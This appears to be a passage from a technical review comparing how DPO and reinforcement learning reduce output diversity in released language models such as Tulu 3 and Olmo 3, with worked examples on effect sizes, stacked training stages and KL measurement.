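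This requires a manageable amount of sampling. Two methods, each run with three values of β and five seeds per value, give 240 checkpoints at eight per run. Sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts from every checkpoint produces 1.9 million outputs, about as many as Ziegler and colleagues generated for PPO training in 2019.

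## Diversity in released models trained with DPO and reinforcement learning

Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint from each training stage, so researchers can measure the diversity of well-trained models without training any themselves. But the developers chose the data, the order of the stages and the stopping points to build good models, and those choices make DPO and reinforcement learning hard to compare.

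### Counting only good outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured effective semantic diversity, so nonsense did not raise a model's score. The study adapted 108 competition programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each task describes the input, such as a list of number pairs, but not what the program should compute from it.

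Each model wrote K = 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the test inputs, however differently their code reads. The score is

$$\text{effective semantic diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different behaviours among valid programs}}{K}$$

Suppose 8 of one model's 32 programs run, and each does something different. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If 28 of another model's 32 programs run but do only 14 different things, its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The second model produces more duplicates but also gives the user more distinct working programs.

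For stories, the researchers used 100 creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini score the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. A pair with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s scores q₁q₂(1 − s), and the researchers averaged this score over 32 sampled pairs per prompt. Two stories of quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 score 0.32, more than the 0.20 for two stories of quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2.

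The common finding that preference tuning reduces diversity reversed when the measure took quality into account. In code, preference-tuned models had much lower embedding diversity than base models (d = −2.29) but higher effective semantic diversity (d = 1.29), where d is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than supervised models did, so their advantage came from writing more programs that ran. However, validity is a weak test of quality, because a program that returns its input unchanged passes.

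### DPO against reinforcement learning in Tulu 3

The study covered Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models and Tulu, a family of openly documented models built on them. These are the effect sizes for DPO against reinforcement learning, where a positive value means that the reinforcement learning models scored higher and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05:

| Measure | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
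| Quality (valid programs, or the judge's score) | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Effective semantic diversity | −0.14 | 0.59* |
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | −0.78* | 0.28 |
| Variety of program structure | −0.60* | – |
| Diversity regardless of quality | −0.01 (embeddings) | −0.40* (judge) |

In code, the reinforcement learning models' programs varied less in wording and structure, but embedding diversity was equal and the number of different working programs was about the same. In stories, the judge scored their outputs as less diverse but somewhat better, and the gain in quality outweighed the loss of diversity. The formula multiplies the judge's diversity score by the qualities of both stories, so raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 makes up for a 21 per cent fall in that score.

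Neither result replicated well on other tasks. On ten other story prompts, effective semantic diversity was lower for reinforcement learning than for DPO (d = −0.45), although the difference could be due to chance. When the programs had to return a list of integers, it was significantly higher for DPO (d = −0.44, p = 0.039).

The sample of models is also small. Shypula and colleagues compared only models from the same family, so their comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning includes just three reinforcement learning models, all from Tulu 3, each tested with three prompt templates. The significance test treats the nine resulting pairs as independent, although two of the three models share the same DPO counterpart.

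Cohen's d doesn't measure the practical size of a difference either. If DPO models score 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 and reinforcement learning models score 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74, d is −2, but few users would notice a gap of 0.02. Comparing effect sizes from different rows can also mislead. Against supervised models, effective semantic diversity in code rose by d = 2.49 with reinforcement learning and by only 0.39 with DPO. But the DPO figure also includes the older Tulu 2 models, and the direct comparison shows no such advantage for reinforcement learning.

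### Reinforcement learning on top of DPO

The larger problem is that the Tulu 3 reinforcement learning models were first trained with DPO. Shypula and colleagues classify a model that went through both stages by the more aggressive one, so they count DPO followed by PPO as PPO. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning to a DPO model.

Suppose DPO lowers a supervised model's semantic diversity from 0.50 to 0.30, and reinforcement learning then lowers it to 0.28. A table that lists "DPO: 0.30" and "RL: 0.28" makes the two methods look about equally harmful, although DPO caused nearly all of the loss. The table also doesn't show how diverse the outputs would have been if reinforcement learning had started from the supervised model. That score might have been 0.45 or 0.15.

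The two stages can also optimize different rewards. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes the last stage of Tulu 3.1 as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, whereas the DPO stage learned from preferences. On competition mathematics, the final model beat the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem but did worse with 256. This suggests that the last stage narrowed the range of solutions the model explores. But the drop at 256 attempts came after DPO, under a different reward, and might not have occurred if reinforcement learning had used the preference reward.

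Stacking also complicates the measurement of KL, because the KL values of successive stages don't add up. Suppose a supervised model gives two answers with a probability of 50 per cent each. DPO shifts them to 90 and 10, and reinforcement learning shifts them back to 50 and 50. The first step has a KL of 0.37 nats and the second 0.51, but the final model is identical to the supervised one, so the KL between them is zero. A comparison at equal KL must therefore measure both models' KL from the same checkpoint, not each stage's KL from the one before it.

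Training the stages in both orders would help separate the effect of a method from that of its place in the sequence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) applies DPO before GRPO in some models and after it in others, but it studies which values the models favour and does not measure diversity. The domain-shift study avoided stacking the methods by starting each one from the same supervised model.

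### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues followed diversity through training instead of comparing only finished models. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The checkpoints form three lines:

- Think models reason at length before answering. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two larger models.
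- Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the supervised Think model and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the average change in Sentence-BERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
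|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both lines that used it. An experiment that measures diversity only from the supervised model onwards would miss this loss. The Instruct figure of −38 reflects a partial recovery. The line started from a Think model that had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, and further fine-tuning on more varied data reduced the loss to 38 per cent.

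DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little left to lose, but that can't fully explain the gap, because DPO also removed a larger share of what Instruct still had, 23 of 62 points (37 per cent) compared with 4 of 38 (11 per cent) for Think. They also argue that when a model already writes very similar answers, the preferred and rejected outputs resemble each other, so DPO has little difference to learn from. The preference data also differed, as the Instruct pairs included longer conversations and comparisons judged by GPT models.

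The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are Sentence-BERT distances, with SFT for supervised fine-tuning:

| Task | Base | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
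| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |

In the Instruct line, DPO cut the diversity of news summaries by two-thirds, while reinforcement learning hardly changed it. On school mathematics, DPO raised diversity and reinforcement learning nearly halved it. The two tasks therefore support opposite conclusions about which method reduces diversity more.

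The stage that reduces diversity most can vary in other open models too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, on story writing with OLMo 2, the previous generation. At 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent. At 13 billion, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 15 per cent and DPO by 26 per cent. An earlier controlled study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024), found that supervised and reward-based training affect next-token diversity and the diversity of whole outputs in different ways.

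The low scores on contested values measure only what the Olmo models say by default. A model that usually gives one view may still argue another if a user asks. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training models towards one side of cultural-value questions with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With more training, the models gave the trained view more often by default and became worse at adopting the opposite view on request. Extra training in recognising which answer fits which view restored much of that ability but left the default answers mostly unchanged, so repeatedly sampling those answers would not detect the recovery.

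### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

None of the three Olmo 3 lines used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing the penalty was meant to allow less restricted updates and did not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. Think and Instruct used the same algorithm but different mixes of prompts. For example, one mathematics dataset supplied 3,000 prompts for Think and 14,000 for Instruct. By contrast, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of models, lists a KL penalty coefficient among its training settings.

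Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the lack of a penalty allowed Think to recover outputs that earlier stages had suppressed. But Instruct was also trained without a penalty and lost diversity, and the study has no Olmo 3 model trained with a penalty for comparison. The recovery could equally come from the verifiable rewards, the fresh samples or Think's very low starting diversity.

RL-Zero's 93 per cent may reflect how little these models changed in training, rather than a tendency of reinforcement learning to preserve diversity. The base model solved 56 per cent of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent, and the final Think model solved 93 per cent. Judges preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity, as GRPO did in the smaller experiment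 by Rath and colleagues.

### Fewer errors or fewer ways to be right

Some of the diversity is lost because the model no longer gives certain wrong answers. To separate this from a loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured Sentence-BERT distance on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct outputs.

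On school mathematics, the distance among all outputs fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct outputs it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the lost diversity therefore remains when only correct answers count. The same calculation for both final models gives these shares:

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct outputs |
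|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 60–71% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 62–65% |
| Programming (HumanEval, Instruct only) | about 10% |

The study's text gives somewhat lower shares for instructions and mathematics. For MBPP it gives 38 per cent, which doesn't match the study's table and is close to the share due to removing errors.

These shares also depend on which prompts enter the calculation. The base model solves fewer problems, and its score for correct outputs covers only those it solved at least twice, which are probably easier. An RL-Zero model trained longer on code solved 66 per cent of HumanEval problems. Its outputs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its correct solutions were more alike (a distance of 0.071 against 0.123). However, the two models' correct solutions came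 from different sets of problems.

A model whose correct answers become less varied gains less from majority voting, in which a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but it added only 0.4 points for Think, which already gave nearly the same answer every time. Higher accuracy also leaves less room for improvement, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off each solved about 49 per cent. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

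Turning off the reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training had built the loss of variety into the weights. Summarization was an exception. Without reasoning, the final Think model's Sentence-BERT distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail articles. Its win rate on the news articles fell from 98 to 50 per cent, so much of the added variety may come from poor summaries. Even so, the same weights can produce quite different diversity scores depending on how someone runs the model.

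### Computing KL from released weights

Shypula et al. and Karouzos et al. measured quality and diversity but not KL divergence. Anyone with the weights of both a trained model and its reference model could calculate it token by token, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 both include the supervised checkpoint, so researchers can measure the KL divergence of the DPO model and the final model from the same point. Outsiders don't have this checkpoint for Llama chat models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* points out that most releases, including Llama 3, omit intermediate checkpoints. One could measure KL from the base model instead, but the result would also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

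Sampling with a cut-off can also make KL infinite. The Olmo study sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. If both models drop the remaining tokens, the trained model can produce a token that the reference model never would. Measuring both KL and diversity on new outputs sampled without a cut-off would avoid this problem.

Think models are also harder to compare at equal KL, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, while an ordinary KL calculation includes it. If the next-token distributions differ by an average of 0.01 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning contributes 100 nats, even if the final answers have hardly changed. The KL of the answers alone would be a fairer match for their diversity, but computing it means averaging over all the reasoning that could lead to each answer.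 Instruct models don't have this problem because they answer directly.

If KL were measured, the Instruct line would provide one point for DPO and another for DPO followed by reinforcement learning, probably at different KL values. Comparing DPO and reinforcement learning at equal KL would still require running reinforcement learning directly from the supervised Instruct checkpoint.
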